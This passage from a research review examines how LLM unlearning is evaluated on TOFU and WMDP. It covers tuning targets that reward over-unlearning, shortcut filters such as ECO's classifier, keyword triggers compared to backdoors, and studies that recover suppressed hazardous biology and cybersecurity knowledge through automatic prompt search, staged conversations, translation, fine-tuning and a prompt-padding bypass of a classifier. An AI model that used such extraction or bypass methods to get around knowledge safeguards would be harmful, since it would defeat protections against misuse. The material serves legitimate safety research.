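| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

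All the figures come from Dorna and colleagues except one. They give the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, but 0.58 fits only the mean that includes privacy. Without privacy, the formula gives

$$H = \frac{2 \times 0.31 \times 0.99}{0.31 + 0.99} \approx 0.47$$

whereas for GradDiff it gives 2 × 0.97 × 0.79 / (0.97 + 0.79) ≈ 0.87. The tuning target therefore puts GradDiff far above the retrained model, which is the standard for perfect unlearning. Six of the eight methods beat the retrained model. With the published 0.58, four still would.

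The retrained model scores only 0.31 on *m* because it can predict much of a true answer without knowing the author. The answers are ordinary English sentences, and one of the four measures counts how many words the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding words. To reach 0.97, a model has to be much worse at predicting these sentences than a model that never saw them. Dorna and colleagues attribute GradDiff's lead to this over-unlearning.

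The harmonic mean makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to whichever score is lower. The effect of a small change in *m* on H, divided by the effect of the same change in *u*, is

$$\frac{\partial H / \partial m}{\partial H / \partial u} = \left(\frac{u}{m}\right)^2$$

For the retrained model, this is (0.99/0.31)², or about 10. A developer who starts from perfect unlearning and follows this target would give up almost ten points of utility for one more point of forgetting. A model with GradDiff's *m* of 0.97 could lose more than two-thirds of its utility and still tie with the retrained model.

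When privacy is included in the score, SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods and GradDiff ranks last. The ranking without privacy used the same models, since their scores on *m*, *u* and privacy are identical in both. Dorna and colleagues had already picked each method's configuration by the mean of *m* and *u*, so privacy affected only the final ranking. GradDiff's last place may therefore be due as much to this selection rule as to the method, since a gentler setting might have had a much better privacy score.

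SimNPO's first place also calls for caution. If the tuning scores match the published ones, no SimNPO setting in the search had a two-part mean above 0.49. The rule would have chosen a SimNPO model that forgot more if the search had produced one with good utility. So SimNPO may have ended up close to the retrained model because none of the settings tried could make it forget much more while keeping good utility.

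Adding privacy penalizes over-unlearning, but the combined score still rewards some of it. An invented model with an *m* of 0.47, a utility of 0.99 and a privacy score of 0.90 forgets more than the retrained model and is easier to tell apart from a model that never saw the data. Yet its three-part mean is 0.71, well above the retrained model's 0.58. A better target would reward an *m* close to the retrained model's 0.31 instead of the highest possible *m*, but Dorna and colleagues exclude the retrained model from tuning, for good reason. They list as open questions which metrics to use for tuning and whether these must differ from the metrics used for ranking.

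### When the learning rate reverses a ranking

Researchers can avoid choosing hyperparameters by score if they give every method the same settings, as five of the eight benchmarks counted by Chew and colleagues did. But this can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one method can damage the model or have no effect when used with another. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, which trains the model away from the forget answers while keeping its other predictions close to the original's. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

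That comparison had no retrained model for judging the right amount of forgetting. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, built one for each of their tests. They fine-tuned image-and-text models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and reference models on the same questions minus the 100 to be forgotten. They repeated only the fine-tuning for the reference models, so these differ from models trained from scratch. They then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, producing 234 unlearned models.

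The references in the main study still answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions correctly, because a capable model can often work out an answer it was never taught. Forget accuracy should therefore fall to about 80% and stop there. Khan and colleagues measured how far each model was from this point with

$$D = |FA - FA^*| + |RA - RA^*|$$

where FA and RA are the model's accuracy on the forget and retain questions, and the asterisks mark the reference model's values. They then ranked the six methods twice, once by lowest forget accuracy and once by lowest D, and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. It is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

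| LLaVA-1.5-7B tested on | Correlation at learning rate 0.00001 | Correlation at learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | +0.87 | −1.00 |
| ScienceQA | +0.96 | −0.87 |

At the low learning rate, ranking methods by forget accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by closeness to the reference. At the high rate on MMBench, it exactly reverses the order of all six methods. The method that trains on random wrong answers has the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, but at the high rate on MMBench its distance from the reference, D, is 1.49, the worst of the six. The reference's two accuracies add up to 1.77, so this method's must add up to only about 0.28, which means it has become bad at almost everything.

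At the high rate, the method closest to the reference continues training on the retain questions and never trains against the forget questions. At the middle rate, gradient difference is closest. At the low rate on MMBench, the closest is SalUn, which trains on wrong answers but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget questions. A researcher who used only one of these rates could have reported any of the three methods as the best, depending on the rate.

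Part of the reversal follows from how D is defined. Once every method's forget accuracy is below the reference, lowering it further adds to the distance. This doesn't make the result wrong, since falling below the reference is over-unlearning, but it makes the −1.00 less surprising. Khan and colleagues also compared the models' predictions on the forget questions with the reference's, which doesn't involve forget accuracy. Across all 234 models, lower forget accuracy went with less similar predictions in all five combinations of model and benchmark, though in one the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

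Requiring a minimum retained accuracy prevents much of the problem. Of the 234 models, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain questions. Among these, lower forget accuracy generally meant a smaller D, with a pooled correlation of +0.47, and the correlation stayed positive for minimums between 60% and 80%. Most of these models hadn't fallen below the reference's forget accuracy, so lowering it further brought them closer to the reference. The familiar rule of lowering forget accuracy while protecting retained accuracy can therefore work quite well if the researcher strictly enforces the minimum retained accuracy. This evidence comes from one family of models and from forget sets of only 100 questions.

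### Restoring retained performance before comparing methods

Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to compare methods that do different amounts of damage. As Dorna and colleagues describe it, the approach selects configurations by a single measure, extraction strength, and then calibrates the models by merging weights. Extraction strength measures how strongly a model has memorised a true answer by how little of it the model needs to complete the rest correctly.

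Calibration mixes each unlearned model's weights with those of the original model, which undoes part of the edit. This is meant to restore performance on the retain set before comparing how much each method has forgotten. An aggressive method needs more of the original model in the mixture, which restores some of the knowledge the method was supposed to remove. It therefore can't gain an advantage through damage that also lowers performance on the retain set. Calibration also removes the need to decide how many points of retained ability one point of forgetting is worth, which Diamant and colleagues' rule left open.

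Dorna and colleagues object that extraction strength alone is too narrow. It was the most reliable of the twelve metrics they tested, but it doesn't penalise over-unlearning or measure whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten subjects. Their results for NPO show why the missing penalty matters. NPO's utility of 0.99 equals the retrained model's, so calibration has almost no retained performance to restore. But NPO scores 0.52 on *m* against the retrained model's 0.31, and its privacy score is 0.06. A comparison that matched the two models on utility and then ranked them by how much they forgot would place NPO above perfect unlearning.

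## Which shortcuts score well on unlearning benchmarks?

An easy way to score well on an unlearning benchmark is to leave the model unchanged and filter its questions or answers. A small program can recognise the forbidden subject and block the reply, while all the information remains in the model. Thaker and colleagues built two such programs and examined a third that other researchers had published. They also made harmless changes to benchmark questions and found that some models with edited weights fail in much the same way as a crude filter.

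### A name filter on TOFU

Each question-and-answer pair in TOFU is about one invented author, whose full name appears in the question or the answer. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the name of any author on the forget list. When it finds one, it replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

| Authors to forget | Share of forget questions refused | Share of retain questions answered correctly |
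|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

The filter missed only one pair, which gives just the author's last name. It also never interferes with TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, because none of them mentions an invented author.

These aren't TOFU's official scores, though. The filter gives zero probability to any answer containing a forgotten name, which leaves the truth ratio, and so the forget quality, undefined. Its fixed refusal also looks nothing like the reference model's invented answers. The filter therefore passes the simpler test of whether a model withholds the answer but does not pass TOFU's strictest measure, although a slightly more elaborate filter can pass both.

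### ECO and the subject line

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called ECO. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, identifies prompts that belong with the forget questions. ECO alters the embeddings of those prompts, the lists of numbers that represent their words, so that the main model receives a garbled question. Other prompts go through unchanged. Changing one number per word is enough, and the main model's weights stay the same.

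The strength of the garbling, σ, is a hyperparameter that Liu and colleagues tune on the benchmark measures themselves. They look for the value that minimises

$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| m_i(\sigma) - v_i \right|$$

where the $m_i$ are $n$ measurements of the model's output on garbled prompts and the $v_i$ are estimates of what a retrained model would get. For four-option questions, the estimate can simply be 25%. A method like this can aim for whatever score counts as success, and changing σ has no effect at all on what the model knows.

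ECO leaves the model unchanged and puts a classifier in front of it, yet one variant scores as nearly perfect unlearning on TOFU. Its forget quality was close to 1 for all three forget sets on both models that Liu and colleagues tried, with no loss of model utility. On WMDP, ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.2% to 24.7% in biology and from 43.1% to 24.4% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.9%. RMU did worse on all three measures in the same comparison.

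The classifier in the first version of the paper separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly. Thaker and colleagues found that it relied on a line that the testing software puts before each question in both benchmarks: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the subject. MMLU subjects often include the word "college", as in "college biology", and WMDP subjects don't. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing.

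Keeping the real test questions out of training would probably not have prevented this. Liu and colleagues trained one classifier on 10% of the WMDP questions and another on 300 imitations written by GPT-4, and the two performed almost identically. Most of their harmless examples were MMLU questions with no subject given, so a classifier could have learned that a missing subject means a harmless question. They addressed this by adding 285 MMLU questions with subjects, but a classifier could still use the subjects themselves as a cue.

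In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues concede that their classifiers had relied only on a question's subject, not its content. They used a larger language model to write 3,000 new problems from WMDP's official forget text, and trained a new classifier without the subject line. They report that the additional data greatly reduced the number of harmless questions it flagged. This properly fixes the flaw, so the 37% figure shouldn't be quoted for the current version of ECO.

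It's less clear how well the repaired method scores. The later version's data table still lists 300 synthetic training questions, not 3,000. In the paper's test of unlearning applied to Zephyr-7B, which aimed to remove law but keep jurisprudence, the law classifier wrongly flagged 8 of the 108 jurisprudence questions. Garbling those eight should lower the model's score by about four correct answers, or 3.6 percentage points, but its published accuracy on jurisprudence is exactly the original 74.1%. At least some of the accuracy figures therefore probably come from the earlier classifiers.

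### A classifier tested on unseen questions

Thaker and colleagues also trained their own classifier, a single linear layer on top of the language model Llama-2-7B. When they trained it on WMDP's forget text, it recognised WMDP questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look different from four-option questions. They then trained it again on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half.

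| Accuracy (%) | Original Zephyr-7B | RMU | Classifier, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |

The first two columns cover all the questions and the last only half of them, so small differences mean little. In biology the classifier matches RMU and does much less damage to the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security. But it loses more on MMLU overall, and it barely works for cybersecurity. Judging from the accuracies, the classifier caught about 50% of the biology questions and 10% of the cybersecurity questions if a blocked question counts as wrong, or about 83% and 22% if the model guesses on blocked questions. Either way, most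 cybersecurity questions got through, so a filter doesn't automatically score well on WMDP, even when its developer has seen half of the questions.

The split was done properly, and the classifier did slightly better on WMDP in the held-out half than on all the questions together. Fresh questions written in the same way therefore don't expose this kind of shortcut.

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to give safer replies, comes with a separate test set. Thaker and colleagues found two papers from 2024, *WPN* and *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, that claim success only on the PKU-SafeRLHF data they used for training. The dataset is meant to make a model safer in general rather than to erase a fixed list of records, so good results on the training examples don't show whether the model has merely learned to handle those examples.

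### A hazardous word in a harmless question

The behaviour of a model edited by RMU can depend on keywords, even though no filter has been added. Thaker and colleagues tested this on MMLU questions, which the edited model should still answer. In each question, they replaced a randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a frequent term in WMDP's forget text. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right.

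An obviously irrelevant option should, if anything, make a question easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher after the change. But the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. These figures must be percentage points. A 28-point fall from RMU's initial MMLU accuracy of 57.1% leaves about 29%, which fits the description of the result as "near-random". A relative fall of 28% would leave 41%.

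Thaker and colleagues also tested RMU combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour. This should make the forgetting harder to undo. When "SARS-CoV-2" was one of the answer options, the combined method scored below chance in every category they tested.

RMU's loss pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one random direction, so a word common in that text may come to cause the push wherever it appears. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare such a word to a backdoor trigger, an input that an attacker plants during training to make a model misbehave later. They argue that the same problem affects methods like NPO, which don't set a random direction but disturb the activations in a similar way.

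Their analysis treats the disturbance as random. Suppose a word from the forget text shifts the activations for a harmless question by a small amount ε, drawn from a normal distribution with variance η in every direction. If J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to the activations, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top} J)$$

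The harm therefore depends on the size of the shift and on how sensitive the output is to it. To lower the sensitivity, Dang and colleagues add a little random noise to the activations for the retain text during training. They report that these models perform much better on harmless questions that contain forget words, while their ordinary forget and retain scores stay about the same. If so, a researcher who chose settings by those scores would have no reason to prefer the more robust model.

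Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. The SARS-CoV-2 experiment supports this for harmless biology, since the edited model can answer a question but fails once someone changes one of the wrong options. The support for hazardous biology is only indirect. WMDP questions presumably contain many of the same words, so the model may fail them for the same reason, but it could also have lost some of the knowledge. Diamant and colleagues' jailbreaks recovered little from RMU on Llama-3-8B, which fits lost knowledge or damage to the model better than it fits certain words simply triggering failure.

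### Two questions at once

Each TOFU question is about one author. Thaker and colleagues paired questions about an author the model should forget with questions about an author it should retain. In one pair, the first question asks for the author born in Astana on a certain date (Nikolai Abilov), and the second asks for an author born in Accra (Adwoa Ampomah). A model that has forgotten Abilov should answer only the second correctly. The reference model does this, giving a vague, invented answer to the first.

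On this pair, the model trained with preference optimization, a TOFU baseline that teaches it to decline questions about forgotten authors, replied only "I'm not sure I can help with that," which also withheld the information it should have kept. ECO's classifier labeled the pair a retain question and let it through, so the model named both authors and revealed information it should have hidden.

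Thaker and colleagues measured the damage on a larger scale, using a standard measure of word overlap to compare the part of each reply about the retained author with the correct answer. Preference optimization and ECO both did well on retain questions asked alone and much worse on the same questions in pairs. In most failures, they treated the whole pair as a forget question. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, though its score had less room to fall because it was already below the other two on single questions. A comparison that used only single questions would have missed this consistency, which was gradient ascent's one advantage.

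Rearranging the test doesn't explain these failures on its own, because the reference model handled the example pair properly and the original model coped with the swapped option. The failures can also occur without an attacker, since a student might easily ask about two writers in one message or mention a virus in a question about cell biology. In *BLUR*, a benchmark from the same university group, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests are misleading because their forget and retain questions are so unlike each other.

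### Filters as safety measures

Thaker and colleagues say that filters can be very effective in practice, possibly more so than editing a model's weights, and that a rule against inspecting queries would exclude some of the best safety tools. The classifier results partly support this. A company that needs only suppression might well prefer a filter that leaves the virology score at 49.4% to an edit that reduces it to 25.9%.

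Liu and colleagues are also open about what ECO is for. They assume that users can send prompts to a model but have no access to its weights, and they aim for "weak unlearning", which means matching the outputs of a retrained model and not its weights. They warn that a user might get past the classifier by surrounding a question with enough neutral text, because it reads only the first or last part of a long prompt. (Checking a long prompt in sections would fix this.)

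Whether a filter is adequate depends largely on who controls the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, point out that a developer who keeps the weights private can monitor and filter inputs and outputs, while anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. A filter is of little use when the weights are public. It also doesn't satisfy a person who asks a company to remove the influence of her records, because it doesn't change the weights those records influenced.

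Filters are a reasonable way to suppress knowledge, but they don't remove it. A benchmark that gives a filter and a retrained model the same score doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. Thaker and colleagues would call attempts to block a general topic "censorship" or "alignment" instead of unlearning.

### WMDP questions that test something else

Other shortcuts are in the questions themselves. A person who knows no virology can sometimes answer a four-option question by choosing the longest and most carefully worded option, or the only one that fits the grammar. O'Brien and colleagues trained new models on text from which they had filtered out dual-use biology, instead of editing a trained model, and they needed to know whether a correct answer reflected knowledge of biology or test-taking skill. They therefore prepared two alternative sets of WMDP biology questions. One is a "robust"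 selection of multiple-choice questions meant to resist such shortcuts. The other uses a cloze format, in which the model has to complete a text instead of picking from lettered options.

Clues like these distort unlearning scores in an awkward direction. Suppose that a model can answer a share *q* of the questions from clues alone and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy without any knowledge of the subject is

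$$q + 0.25\,(1 - q)$$

which is 40% if *q* is 20%. A model with all of its hazardous biology removed would then score 40%. A researcher who looks for the lowest accuracy would pass it over for a model that scores 25%, which must have lost its ability to use the clues too. The easiest way to do that may be to disrupt how the model handles multiple-choice questions, which leaves the biology alone.

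Questions about harmless knowledge raise the target in the same way. The 30% floor that *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* calculated for WMDP cybersecurity assumed that Gemma 2 9B would answer the 20 harmless questions in the sample no better than the rest. That is conservative, because the harmless ones tend to be more basic. If the model got all 20 right, the floor would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 20}{128} \approx 0.37$$

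Zephyr-7B starts from a lower accuracy, 44%, and the original assumption gives it a floor of about 28%. RMU's 28.2% is almost exactly at that floor, and ECO's 24.4% is below it. The sample is too small to draw much from a four-point gap, but the gap does suggest that the last few points of a "better" (lower) cybersecurity score may not be an improvement.

WMDP's forget text may not contain what the questions ask about. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget text for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, leaving out very common words. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. These figures are rough. Many matches were coincidences, where the text used the word but didn't teach the answer. The search could also miss real overlap when the answer was a number or a short command, because it had no long word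 to find.

A method that removed only what the model could have learned from this forget text might leave much of the model's cybersecurity score unchanged. To get close to 25%, a method has to affect knowledge the text doesn't contain. That could be a success, since the aim is to unlearn a whole field. It could also mean that the model now does badly on anything resembling computer security. RMU's 20-point loss on MMLU's computer security questions suggests that at least part of its low WMDP score came from such a broad effect.

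## Do methods chosen by benchmark score survive harder tests?

Diamant and colleagues built WMDP++, a harder version of WMDP that adds two measurements to the usual scores. It measures the model's accuracy on the hazard questions when someone tries to extract the knowledge, and its accuracy on safe questions close to the hazardous topics, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity.

### Similar scores, different models

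Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models. They either chose settings by ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores or used weights that the methods' inventors had released. The methods were RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM (which trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would) and OrthoGrad (which removes the part of each unlearning step that conflicts with the retain text).

They made three kinds of extraction attempt. One automatically searches for text to put in front of a question, and the other two stage a conversation before asking the question. The table gives the highest accuracy any of the three achieved in biology.

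| Accuracy (%) | Hazard questions | Hazard questions, best extraction | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, original** | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| **Zephyr-7B, original** | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
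| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO have nearly the same ordinary benchmark score, but under extraction the SimNPO model regained 79% of the accuracy it had lost, while the RMU model regained only 7%.

The ordinary score also poorly predicts how the other methods rank under extraction. Across the five methods, the Spearman correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under extraction is +0.1 for biology on Llama-3-8B and −0.8 on Zephyr-7B. For cybersecurity, it is +0.7 on Llama-3-8B and −0.1 on Zephyr-7B. With only five methods, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance, and they give no reason to think that a lower WMDP score means the knowledge is harder to recover.

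The extraction figures are better evidence about whether knowledge was removed than about the risk of misuse. The automatic search, which usually recovered the most, needs a copy of the original model to guide it, and anyone with that copy could ask it the questions directly. Attempts that didn't use the original model often recovered much less. The search raised OrthoGrad's accuracy on Llama-3-8B to 62.5%, but both conversational attempts left it at 24.7%. ELM on Zephyr-7B was an exception, since a staged conversation alone raised its accuracy to 54.1%.

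The search also used some WMDP questions to find its text and was then scored on the full set, which could inflate the results a little. However, the "best extraction" column can understate the worst case because it leaves out the plain question. For example, SimNPO on Zephyr-7B answered 45.6% correctly when asked plainly but at most 41.4% under extraction.

### Is RMU's resistance removal or damage?

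The Llama-3-8B RMU model that resisted extraction was also badly damaged. The cybersecurity version was damaged even more. It scored below chance on MMLU and answered 25 of the 100 safe questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

The cybersecurity results suggest that this model failed by answering every question with the same letter. It scored 26.57% on the hazard questions both before and after the two conversational extraction attempts, and those attempts brought the SimNPO model to exactly the same score. Two models guessing independently on 1,987 questions would be unlikely to agree so closely. More probably, both were always choosing one letter, which is correct for 26.57% of the questions. Almost any extraction attempt would fail on a model whose answers don't depend on the question, even if the hazardous knowledge is still in the model.

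Damage doesn't always explain resistance, though. In biology, SimNPO on Llama-3-8B did slightly worse than RMU on MMLU and about as badly on the safe questions, yet extraction recovered most of its hazardous knowledge. Some of its apparent damage may therefore have been suppression too. Running the same extraction attempts on the safe questions would help settle this, because any knowledge they recovered could not have been destroyed.

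RMU on Zephyr-7B is the best candidate for a real gain, because extraction raised its hazard accuracy by only five points. Its main drawback was the 51-point fall on the nearby safe questions.

The 51-point fall on the safe biology questions is much too large to be chance, since the standard error with 100 questions is at most five points. But it could reflect a lost ability to handle questions in this style, and not only lost knowledge of biology. GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, four for each of 25 topics, with instructions to match the depth and style of the hazardous ones. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, and GPT-5.2 was one of the models that checked the biology ones. The original models answered 98% to 100% of the safe biology questions correctly but only 66% to 69% of the hazardous ones, so the safe set is evidently easier or contains clues to the answers.

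Another experiment by Diamant and colleagues shows how much a question's style and context can affect accuracy. They put a few answered questions before each new one. For ELM on Zephyr-7B, examples from the safe set raised accuracy on other safe questions from 28% to 93%, and examples from MMLU's biology exams raised hazard accuracy from 27% to 56%. Most of the knowledge this model seemed to have lost was suppressed, and ordinary exam questions were enough to bring it out. For RMU on the same base model, however, putting safe questions first lowered accuracy on other safe questions from 47% to 25%.

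### Rephrasing and the tenfold rise

Milder changes to the questions can also raise an unlearned model's score. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU by rewording the questions, translating them, or putting five answered exam questions before them. LLMU trains a model away from the forget text while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's.

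Doshi and Stickland's largest increases were more than tenfold. For LLMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a translation raised WMDP accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4% in biology and from 1.0% to 17.8% in cybersecurity. These increases look so large partly because the starting accuracies are far below the 25% expected from guessing. They counted a reply as wrong if it didn't contain one of the options, and this model rarely gave one.

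The reported figures give a rough estimate of how rarely the model answered before the translation. In biology, it was right on 59.4% of the questions it answered but only 3.0% of all questions, so it answered about 5% of them. After the translation it answered about 77%, and 48.6% of those answers were correct. Translation mainly got the model to answer more often. Since 48.6% is well above chance, the model must have kept a good deal of its biology knowledge. The cybersecurity score of 17.8% is harder to interpret because, even after an eighteenfold rise, it is lower than guessing on every question would give.

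The way Doshi and Stickland picked their models helps to explain the low starting points. They evaluated checkpoints until one scored below 20% on the unlearning benchmark, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on a test of chatbot replies. A model with no hazardous knowledge that guessed on every question would score about 25% and be rejected. To get below 20%, a model has to leave many questions unanswered or actively avoid the right option. This selection rule therefore excluded clean removal and favoured models that had stopped answering properly. (For RMU on Zephyr-7B they used the released weights instead.)

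Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned with RMU resisted every rephrasing of the WMDP questions. When it did answer, its accuracy stayed below 35%, which Doshi and Stickland treated as too close to chance to be useful. This agrees with Diamant and colleagues' results for RMU on the related Llama-3-8B. However, both results come from prompting, which does not change the model's weights.

### Further training brings the knowledge back

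When Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on general web text, almost everything came back.

| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |

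Brief training on general web text could hardly have taught the models this much specialised biology, so they must have kept it. Doshi and Stickland, and Diamant and colleagues, used the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B, released by RMU's inventors. That model still had nearly all of its hazardous knowledge, although it had looked the most likely to have lost it because extraction raised its score only to 36%.

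Training an unlearned model on related text might teach it the answers again, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used text that left the answers out. For WMDP, they took 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model write general background paragraphs that answered none of the test questions. They trained unlearned models on these paragraphs, then asked them 70 WMDP questions without the four answer options. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10.

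The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.27, and training on the background paragraphs then raised it to 6.2. Models unlearned with four other methods, including NPO, recovered to between 4.97 and 6.14. In one published example, the original model begins by saying that it can't engineer viruses. The further training may have weakened that habit, so the slight rise above the original score shouldn't be read as extra knowledge.

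Hu and colleagues also ran a small controlled version with lists of common first names. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model went back to producing "Mark" in every test after 17 steps if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, but never did if it had appeared once. Since "Mark" was absent from the retraining text, the association must have survived unlearning.

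Hu and colleagues' RMU results depended on the form of the test. Retraining easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten material.

### Different stress tests favour different methods

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no family that resisted every kind of recovery. Among methods without special protection, NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference generally held up better when the model was trained on part of the forget text. Training on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, could reverse the order, with RMU more resistant than NPO on multiple-choice questions. A researcher who adds only one stress test to her selection rule may therefore choose a method that is weak against another kind of recovery.

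Fan and colleagues contradict Diamant and colleagues on jailbreaks, although both groups used the same kind of automatic search on WMDP biology and closely related Llama models. Fan and colleagues found methods like RMU generally vulnerable and NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference more resistant. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the groups tested differently tuned models. Resistance to extraction is a property of a particular set of weights, so choosing a given method doesn't guarantee it.

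Fan and colleagues suspect that the more resistant methods do better partly because they damage the model, since a model that can't write coherently can't reveal much. The NPO model did about as well as the RMU model on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but much worse when it had to follow instructions or write out solutions to mathematics problems. Lowering numerical precision can also make damage look like forgetting. With 4-bit numbers, the RMU-type models lost some accuracy on WMDP, but they lost much more on MMLU.

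Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to separate resistance from collapse by looking inside the model. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the prediction loss over a text, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Putting these averages in a list F, they computed how much unlearning had changed it:

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

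A large Δ on ordinary Wikipedia text means the edit affected much more than its target. Eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B then received the same limited amount of retraining on WMDP.

| Methods | Δ on Wikipedia text | Hazard accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2–2.2% | 6 to 30 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11–15% | 0 to 1 |
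| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | about 0 |

RMU regained 27 points. The methods in the second row regained almost nothing because their models had collapsed, and those in the last row had nothing to regain because they had barely changed the model. Both groups would look like successful removal if judged only by the points regained. A researcher may not need Δ to catch this, because the collapsed models had also lost a lot of general accuracy and the barely changed ones still answered the hazard questions.

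### When recovery is overstated

A rise in multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. In one test, two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been unlearned, one with RMU and the other with a variant of it. Removing a single direction from their activations raised WMDP biology accuracy from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%, respectively. But in a small sample of newly correct answers, the models' written reasoning supported the chosen option only 40% and 47% of the time. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the answer or was unrelated to it.

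Those figures need a baseline, because unlearning had made the models' reasoning worse in general. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer 63% and 60% of the time. Relative to that baseline, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the recovery looks genuine, so multiple-choice scores overstated it.

Some apparent recovery of unlearned knowledge is only a repair of the model's general abilities. Training on school mathematics problems raised the WMDP biology accuracy of a gradient-difference model from 26% to 54%, but it also raised its MMLU accuracy from 25% to 55%. The model had regained its general ability to answer test questions, so the gain is weak evidence that the unlearning had targeted biology at all. General repair can't explain the result for an RMU model given the same training, whose WMDP accuracy rose from 28% to 70% while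 its MMLU accuracy fell by three points.

### How much of this did tuning cause?

None of these experiments shows that choosing settings by benchmark score made the results worse. The methods might suppress knowledge at every setting, in which case choosing settings differently would not have helped.

To measure the effect of tuning, a researcher would have to search the same settings for the same method twice. Let *b* be the configuration she would choose by benchmark score, *r* the one she would choose by a recovery test, and *k* the hazard accuracy that a third, unused test can recover. Then the effect of the selection rule is

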